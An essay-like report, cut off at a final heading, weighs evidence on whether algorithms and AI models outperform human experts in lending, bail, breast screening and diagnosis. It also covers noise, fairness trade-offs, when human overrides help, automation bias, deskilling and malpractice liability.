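In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas clearly beat the experts in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts clearly won in 6–16%. An earlier article by Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, answered the objection that statistics about groups mean nothing for an individual.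 A lender that knows 30% of similar borrowers default has good reason to hesitate over an applicant, even though that applicant will either repay or not.

Algorithms and people performed about equally well in many comparisons, and people disagree about how to count a tie. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) count ties as wins for the algorithm because it costs less. That is reasonable for a bank, but a borrower benefits from a tie only if the bank passes on the saving or answers sooner.

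Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula. Such facts are rare, though, and people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to think they have found one more often than they have.

### Noise

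Even a crude formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, and people do not. Two underwriters may price the same policy differently, and one underwriter may price it differently on Monday and on Friday. This unwanted variation is noise, whereas bias is error in a consistent direction. Both add to the total error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Thought Economics that bias and noise enter this equation "on the same basis".

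Suppose the right loan for a certain kind of applicant is £10,000. One loan officer is generous and lends £12,000 on a good day and £10,000 on a bad one. Her colleague is cautious and lends £10,000 or £8,000. Each applicant is equally likely to meet either officer in either mood. A formula would lend all of them £11,000. In thousands of pounds, the errors are:

| Who decides | Loan | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
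|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous officer | 12 or 10 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cautious officer | 10 or 8 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either officer, at random | 12, 10, 10 or 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Formula | 11 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula's mean squared error is half the officers', even though they lend the right amount half the time and it never does, because squaring makes a £2,000 mistake count four times as much as a £1,000 one. If the bank cared only about the average size of its mistakes, the officers and the formula would tie at £1,000. A formula that lent everyone £12,000 would be perfectly consistent, but its mean squared error would be 4, twice that of the officers.

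A firm can measure how much its employees' judgments differ by giving several of them the same cases separately, even if it doesn't know the right answers. Kahneman and colleagues did this at two financial firms, whose executives expected any two employees to differ by 5–10%. The average differences were 48% and 60%, and employees with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as the rest.

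In an audit of an insurance company, underwriters pricing identical policies differed by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters by 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. A 55% difference is roughly one underwriter quoting £800 and another £1,400. Such an audit cannot establish which quote was right, but it shows that a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter priced the policy.

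Doctors' judgments are noisy too. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, reviewed 14 studies, including an old survey that asked surgeons about 19 test cases and later asked them again. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed on only five cases. On 12 cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed the second time. Half of the 14 studies relied on surveys or questionnaires, and none set out to study noise as such, so they are better evidence that noise exists in medicine than of how much harm it does.

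A simple rule can reduce noise without much data. Kahneman and colleagues recommend a "reasoned rule," which gives equal weight to six to eight facts that obviously bear on the outcome, such as a borrower's assets and debts. They report that in many settings such rules are about as accurate as statistical models fitted to past outcomes. A regulator that wants consistency could therefore publish a short formula that anyone can check, and may lose little accuracy.

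Language models are not guaranteed to be consistent. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), researchers ran one model twice on the same 50 court judgments, with the same settings and deliberate randomness turned off. They measured agreement by F1, which reaches 100% when two lists match exactly. Agreement on which legal issues each judgment contained was 78.3% between the two runs and 88.1% between two human experts. The gap was wider for citations, at 73.2% for the model and 97.1% for the experts.

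A model can also reproduce inconsistency that it learned from people. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared experts and language models on assessments for disability benefits. In both groups, ratings of how well a person functioned were not statistically significantly related to decisions to grant the benefit. Decisions would have cost less if the models had replaced the experts, but they would not have been more coherent.

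### Bail and the missing outcomes

The best-known modern comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), is about bail and uses records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict who would fail to appear in court if released, the only risk that New York law let judges consider. The model used the current charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race or sex.

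Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut failures by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures. (The paper calls these failures "crime" for short, though the researchers also found reductions when they looked at actual offences, including violent ones.)

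These estimates face the selective labels problem. The records show what a defendant did only if a judge released them, just as a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. If judges jailed people for good reasons that were not recorded, such as threatening behaviour in the courtroom, a model could wrongly rate them as safe and nobody would find out. An article from the Minneapolis Fed adds that the missing outcomes may also push people towards harsh decisions, because no one can observe the mistakes those decisions cause.

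Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those 90 miss court. Stricter judges see similar defendants but release only 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90 and use the model to pick the ten riskiest to jail. Because all 90 were released, the researchers can check whether each of those ten missed court. If six did, jailing the ten would leave 12 people who missed court, compared with 15 under the stricter judges, and both approaches would jail 20 of every 100 defendants.

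That comparison doesn't require estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved. It does assume that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, which is plausible because the courts assigned cases largely by who was on shift. It also assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at spotting risky defendants. The larger figures of 24.7% and 41.9% come from ranking all defendants, which required assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. When the researchers instead assumed that the jailed were riskier than they looked, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

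This study's gains come from a simulation in which the model decided alone. Achieving them in practice would require judges to follow the model, and judges in Kentucky soon stopped following the one they used.

### Breast screening

Having two people judge separately can also reduce noise, which is one reason European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether software could replace some of the second readings. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either the usual double reading or AI-supported screening.

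The software gave each scan a risk score, sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Unlike the autonomous eye test, it never cleared anyone by itself. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screen and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed only to test whether AI was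 no more than 20% worse. AI narrowly met that standard, since the results were compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise.

There is stronger evidence that screening found more cancers in the AI group. Screening with AI caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) under double reading, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. But although screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have appeared only after the two years of follow-up, in which case finding them early was useful. Others might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

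For a health authority short of radiologists, a trial showing that the software greatly reduces their workload with no clear loss of safety is still a good reason to adopt it. Many Swedish regions have already begun doing so.

### Language models against doctors

In *Science* in April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1-preview, a general-purpose language model, with physicians on randomly chosen patients from a Boston emergency department. The model gave a correct or very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). It beat two experienced physicians using only the records available at the time (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The researchers did not tidy those records first, which avoided a common weakness of earlier tests (Fortune, 2026).

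The model worked alone, but its answers were second opinions for research and did not affect anyone's care. In Meehl's terms, it did better at combining information, which nurses and doctors had already collected by talking to the patients, examining them and deciding what to write down. Medical Brief quotes a warning that the study "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use", and a diagnostic score leaves out much of what could go wrong, such as a dangerous treatment after a correct diagnosis.

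Microsoft's MAI-DxO also chooses which tests to order, simulating a panel of clinicians who work through a case step by step. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The tests it chose had lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). But the comparison was a simulation with unusually hard cases, which a generalist would often refer to a specialist.

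The result was similar in more ordinary cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians with four leading language models and Doctorina, a clinical AI system, on 150 synthetic primary-care consultations. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians. Its lead over individual physicians ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Chance explains some of that spread, because each physician handled only about 30 cases, but the spread also suggests that how much a patient would gain from the software depends greatly on which doctor they would otherwise have seen.

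These results make it hard to argue that doctors diagnose better than software from a written file. They don't measure whether patients end up healthier when the software decides. MASAI came closer to measuring that because it followed real women for two years.

### Lending

In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams report a randomised experiment with real car loans in America. Loans underwritten by an algorithm alone earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

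Random assignment also avoids much of the selective labels problem, because the lender can compare the loans that each method produced without knowing how refused applicants would have behaved. Human underwriters lagged furthest behind the algorithm on complicated loans. The researchers suggest that people struggle to weigh so many details, and that car dealers, who want every sale to go through, can influence a person more easily than a program. The second explanation matters to a regulator because it means an algorithm can outperform skilled underwriters simply because dealers cannot persuade it.

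The result agrees with the FHA's experience. Removing human underwriters from some high-risk mortgages did not noticeably raise the affected borrowers' default rate. However, both studies measure success by repayment or profit. Wrongly refusing applicants costs a lender little, so the lender's experiment could favour an algorithm that does it often.

### Fairness between groups

Those wrong refusals may be more common in one group than another, even when the score is accurate for both. Suppose a bank scores 100 applicants from each of two groups as low or high risk and refuses everyone scored as high risk. In both groups, 10% of low-risk applicants and 50% of high-risk applicants would default.

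| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, approved | 80 | 50 |
| High risk, refused | 20 | 50 |
| Would repay, in total | 82 | 70 |
| Would repay but refused | 10 | 25 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 12% | 36% |

The score is fair in the sense that "high risk" means the same thing for everyone. But a good borrower in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. The bank could narrow the gap by accepting some high-risk applicants from group B, but it would then be treating people with the same score differently because of their group. American law forbids lenders to do that by race.

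Better engineering cannot remove this conflict entirely. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a score cannot satisfy both kinds of fairness unless the groups have equal default rates or the score predicts perfectly. The proof also applies to a human underwriter's estimates. With a formula, though, the bank can calculate the gap, and someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

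Better data can reduce the conflict. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for disadvantaged groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approvals. The noise in the title is uncertainty in the data, which even a perfectly consistent formula would pass on to its results.

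Automation has had mixed effects on discrimination. Robert Bartlett and colleagues, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than equally risky borrowers. These differences at online lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, were smaller than elsewhere for some FHA loans but about the same for mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Automating the decision may remove a loan officer's prejudice, but the lender still chooses what its algorithm charges and to whom it markets its loans.

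### When the advantage does not carry over

An algorithm that performs well in one setting may perform poorly in another. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic, which makes hospital record software, had developed the system and reported that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis a higher risk score 76–83% of the time. In the Michigan test it did so 63% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

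An algorithm's benefit can also depend on the practice it replaces. MASAI saved work by removing second readings, but in the United States only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The trial also used one AI system, one type of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists, and it collected no data on ethnicity. A programme with other machines or less experienced staff might do better or worse.

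A lending scorecard can become less accurate over time in two ways. Suppose one built in good years predicts that 5% of borrowers near the cut-off will default, and in a recession 10% do. If it still ranks borrowers correctly, the bank can raise the cut-off. But if the recession mainly hits restaurant workers who had never missed a payment, the ranking is wrong too, and the bank needs new data before it can fix the formula. Those data arrive slowly because loans take months or years to go bad. Underwriters who read the news might notice the change sooner, but the comparisons since Meehl give little reason to trust their estimates of how much it matters.

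Studies of language models can be out of date by the time they are published. The emergency-room study in *Science* tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and hospitals could already buy stronger models when the study came out. It therefore probably understates what current systems can do. But a new version can still fail where the old one succeeded, so a regulator that approves or requires a particular model needs someone to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier replaces it.

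## What human oversight adds and what it loses

The usual safeguard against a wrong algorithmic decision is a person who can overrule it, but wrong decisions get harder to find as the algorithm improves.

### When overrides help

An algorithm decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer checks them all and reverses 100 decisions, correcting 40 mistakes and making 60 new ones. The number of right decisions falls from 900 to 880.

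If she reverses n decisions, and a share p of them were wrong, the number of right decisions changes by:

np − n(1 − p) = n(2p − 1)

When all mistakes are equally harmful, human overrides help only if more than half of them correct the algorithm's mistakes.

The reviewer in the example isn't careless. If she had picked 100 cases at random, only about ten would have been wrong, so she is four times better than chance at finding mistakes. She caught 40% of the algorithm's mistakes and reversed less than 7% of its right decisions. But there were nine times as many right decisions for her to spoil. If she caught and spoiled decisions at the same rates with other algorithms, the results would be:

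| Right before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 53 | 827 |
| 900 | 40 | 60 | 880 |
| 950 | 20 | 63 | 907 |

The reviewer improves the worst of the three algorithms and degrades the other two. A review step that helped when a firm introduced it can start to make decisions worse after the supplier upgrades the software, even if the reviewers are as skilled as before.

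The threshold of one half changes when some mistakes are worse than others. Call the cost of the mistake that a good override prevents S, and the cost of the mistake that a bad override causes C. Overrides then help if pS is greater than (1 − p)C, or:

p > C / (C + S)

If missing a disease is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, a doctor who orders a test for a patient the software cleared needs to be right more than one time in ten, compared with more than nine times in ten for cancelling a test the software recommended. If all 100 overrides in the first example had been extra tests, the number of correct decisions would still have fallen to 880, but the reviewer would have found 40 missed cases while ordering 60 unnecessary tests. At nine to one, the benefit of finding those cases outweighs the harm of the unnecessary tests.

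A regulator can therefore require human review for only one outcome. Medicare's WISeR programme requires a clinician to confirm each refusal but lets the software approve requests by itself.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision.

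The researchers used Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). When the person was better alone, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

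| Share of right answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, people using the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. A regulator deciding whether to require human review needs the comparison with the AI alone, though a firm could truthfully advertise the 14-point gain.

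Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By late October the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

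More capable models have therefore not solved the problem. But the average hides large differences between tasks, and the analysis covers only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to test models that are no longer the best available. The researchers also made only small checks of the agents' work. They found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but could not establish that dividing the work was the reason.

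### Judges who overrule a risk score

The people making the decisions in most of these experiments had little at stake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied real bail decisions in 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. A risk score recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which the score recommended detention.

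A judge may override the score because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they used the records of more lenient judges to fill in the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

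On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The best judges resembled the rest in age, politics and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the best judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

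Letting only the best judges override the score would require identifying them reliably. Angelova and colleagues could not do so even with more than three years of records, because their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. A bank with a dozen underwriters would find it even harder.

These judges also had little information. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is strong evidence against that kind of oversight, but weaker evidence against oversight by a judge who spends half an hour questioning a defendant.

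Judges also respond to a recommendation for reasons other than accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared similar cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge, who can point to it if the defendant commits a crime, much as an FHA lender can point to the official scorecard.

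Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' use of algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, but misconduct by defendants barely changed.

### Radiologists with a second opinion

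A radiologist usually knows things about a patient that the software does not, so she should have a better chance of improving on it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays in four conditions: with no other information, with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers then compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

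The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its estimates moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and fell when it gave an intermediate one. Giving the radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their answers about 4% closer to the specialists'.

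Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two estimates as independent evidence, even though both came from the same X-ray.

The second error, treating the software's warning as independent evidence, can make a radiologist overestimate the chance of disease. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having the disease, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a faint shadow on the image triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If the software has reacted only to the same shadow, its warning adds no information. A radiologist who counts it as new evidence triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, and concludes that the probability is 69%.

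Given these errors, the researchers calculated that the best system would send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who had seen the AI's answer. Many more cases would go to the assisted radiologist if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, so a current system would probably handle a larger share of the cases. The experiment also used the specialists' opinion as a stand-in for the truth, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

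Combining separate answers from people and AI can work well. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models did better than groups of either kind alone, because the two made different mistakes. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. A reviewer who sees the algorithm's answer before forming their own risks repeating its mistakes.

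### Automation bias

The radiologists gave the software too little weight, but people can also give it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms: errors of omission, such as when a nurse fails to act because no alarm has sounded, and errors of commission, such as when a nurse follows the machine's advice although the patient's condition plainly contradicts it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

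Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. He also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the newer one they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Neither result establishes that explanations help a reviewer find the algorithm's mistakes.

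Automation bias makes a high rate of agreement hard to interpret. When doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that Utah's prescription software recommended, the software may have been good or the doctors may have been too trusting. A regulator could tell these apart by having a firm add files with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

Reviewers may also do better if they record their own decision before they see the algorithm's. Green considers this promising, but it uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

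### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on software for long enough may also become worse at the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

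| | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused and motivated when working without the software.

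But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed nearly twice as many examinations. The patients differed too, although the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which would happen if their earlier results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

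In the third row of the table, detection with the AI on was lower than before the AI arrived, though chance could explain the difference. A busier clinic, a different mix of patients, or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for could have lowered both of the later figures.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which could have affected detection considerably. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, however, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy still takes the risk seriously enough to propose training for doctors who use AI. Its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* includes requirements for maintaining their competence.

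If the Polish doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months, while still doing nearly half of their examinations without the software. Occasional unaided practice might then be too little to maintain reviewers' skills. The loss would matter most where the reviewer is also the backup, because she would be out of practice when the system failed.

### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

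Green argues that a weak safeguard can be worse than none. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". He concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

His second conclusion, which builds on the first, is that officials who believe a reviewer will catch an algorithm's mistakes will approve one they would otherwise have rejected. The agency can praise the software for being more accurate than its staff and, when critics object, reply that the staff have the final say. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee who accepted the output.

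Green's main example is a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but let judges consult it in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and the court's doubts apply in full if it does.

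He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. People improved on AI that performed worse than they did, and Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These cases don't justify the policies he criticises, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm believing it is better than their staff. His evidence also supports letting a good algorithm sometimes decide alone. He resists this conclusion partly because a fixed rule cannot respond to individual circumstances, but that is a reason to keep a person only if the person can respond to them well.

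### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers often add a person carelessly, but think better rules could make the combination work. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they expect a person and a machine together to have the strengths of both, and overlook the problems that arise only when the two are combined, such as automation bias.

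Their first recommendation is to decide what the person is for. A person may be there to correct mistakes, but also to take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, slow the process down or help people deal with the system. She may be there because being judged by a machine alone seems degrading, or so that somebody can be held responsible. Sometimes her role is just to preserve a human job.

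These roles call for different people and rules. Someone who takes over in an emergency needs regular practice and a working off-switch. Someone who explains a refused loan needs time with the applicant and access to the reasons, but does not need to predict defaults better than the algorithm. The override arithmetic therefore applies only to the person whose job is to correct mistakes. A borrower's right to a human review might be worthwhile even if it never made lending more accurate, but in that case lawmakers should not defend it as a check on errors.

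Second, Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system, including the software's design, the person's abilities and the organisation around them. They take railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models. For a bank, this might mean testing underwriters and software together on old loans before launch, limiting how many files one underwriter may review in a day, and making sure nobody loses a bonus for slowing the queue.

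They take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide, and joke that they disagree among themselves. Their proposal is compatible with Green's, since both call for evidence about how the person and the software perform together. Green's sets a clearer limit, because an agency may not use the algorithm if that evidence is missing. Regulating the whole system is more flexible but demands more of the regulator, which would need engineers and psychologists as well as lawyers.

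### When a person adds value

A person can improve on a good algorithm if she knows a relevant fact that it lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The clinical history helped the radiologists in this way, and the best bail judges seem to have used similar information. But if the same fact matters in many cases, giving it to the algorithm is better.

Rare cases are harder to automate because past data contain few examples of them. The FHA partly allows for this by sending a loan to a human underwriter if the file contains information that its scorecard cannot evaluate. An algorithm can also flag cases in which its prediction is uncertain. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, suppose the algorithm flags 200 as uncertain. It gets 116 of those right and 784 of the other 800, for a total of 900. If a person decides only the 200 flagged cases, without seeing the algorithm's answers, and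 gets 150 right, the total rises to 934. Her 75% accuracy is lower than the algorithm's 90% across all cases, but higher than its 58% on the cases she decides.

Referring only uncertain cases to a person fails when the algorithm gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as it may when conditions change or data go missing. A reviewer who sees many cases may notice the problem. If prescription software suddenly recommends renewal for every patient on one drug, the cause is more likely a broken link to the pharmacy records than a run of healthy patients. Correcting those renewals one by one would leave the fault in place, so the reviewer needs the authority to stop the software and a contact who can repair it.

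## Who answers for a wrong automated decision

When neither the software nor its reviewer catches a mistake, the person it harms has to find somebody to hold responsible. The software can't be held responsible because it is not a legal person and has no money to pay compensation.

Suppose a woman arrives at an American emergency department with the symptoms of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug may prevent lasting damage if a clot is blocking an artery in her brain, but it could make things far worse if she has a bleed, so a radiologist checks a CT scan first. He misses a small bleed, she gets the drug, and she suffers permanent brain damage.

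A patient who sues over a radiologist's wrong diagnosis would normally sue for negligence. She has to prove that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The dispute is usually about the breach, which depends on the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. A wrong diagnosis alone does not prove a breach, because competent doctors make mistakes too.

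If a radiologist misses a bleed after following software that wrongly cleared the scan, the law treats his reliance on the software as a medical judgement like any other, according to *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019). He is liable if a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed.

If the software correctly flagged a bleed and the doctor overruled it, the doctor was not necessarily negligent, since he may have had a good reason. But the patient's lawyer has a record of the correct warning that the doctor rejected.

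If he did not use the software, she must prove that a competent radiologist would have used it and that it would have found this bleed. The second could be hard to prove because she would need that day's version of the software, and the supplier may have updated it since.

### How a court can require an algorithm

If she won that last case, other hospitals would have a strong reason to buy the software even without a regulator's order. American courts have made equipment compulsory this way before. In 1928 a tugboat called the *T.J. Hooper* was caught in a storm off the Atlantic coast without a working radio to receive weather warnings. Carrying one was not yet customary, but Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that going without was negligent. A whole trade, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

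In a 1947 case Hand put the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm.

Suppose the software costs $5 a scan, and its false alarms add an average of $15 in extra checks. Radiologists miss a serious bleed in one scan in 1,000 without it and one in 2,000 with it, and each missed bleed does $200,000 of harm. The software prevents one miss in every 2,000 scans, a benefit of $100 a scan for a cost of $20 a scan. By Hand's test, a hospital that doesn't use it is negligent. With the same costs and harm, the hospital could go without the software and not be negligent only if it prevented fewer than one miss in 10,000 scans.

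Medicine was long an exception, because American courts let doctors defend themselves by showing that they had followed their profession's custom. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington state rejected that defence, holding that ophthalmologists should have given a patient under 40 a cheap pressure test for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely test patients that young. No other court followed the decision directly, but by 2009 almost half of the states had replaced custom with a standard of reasonable care.

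Courts can also endorse a technology too early. Initial studies suggested that electronically monitoring babies' heart rates during labour would halve deaths in labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined this, but Froomkin and colleagues note that the malpractice verdicts continued, and American hospitals came to use the monitors in about 85% of births. An algorithm that courts adopted on early evidence could be just as hard to drop.

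The pressure is much weaker in finance, because a lender generally owes an applicant no duty to lend and courts seldom award damages in negligence for a purely financial loss. Even in medicine, a hospital learns of its duty only from a verdict, whereas a statute requiring automation would specify in advance which decisions it covered.

### Could malpractice law drive out doctors?

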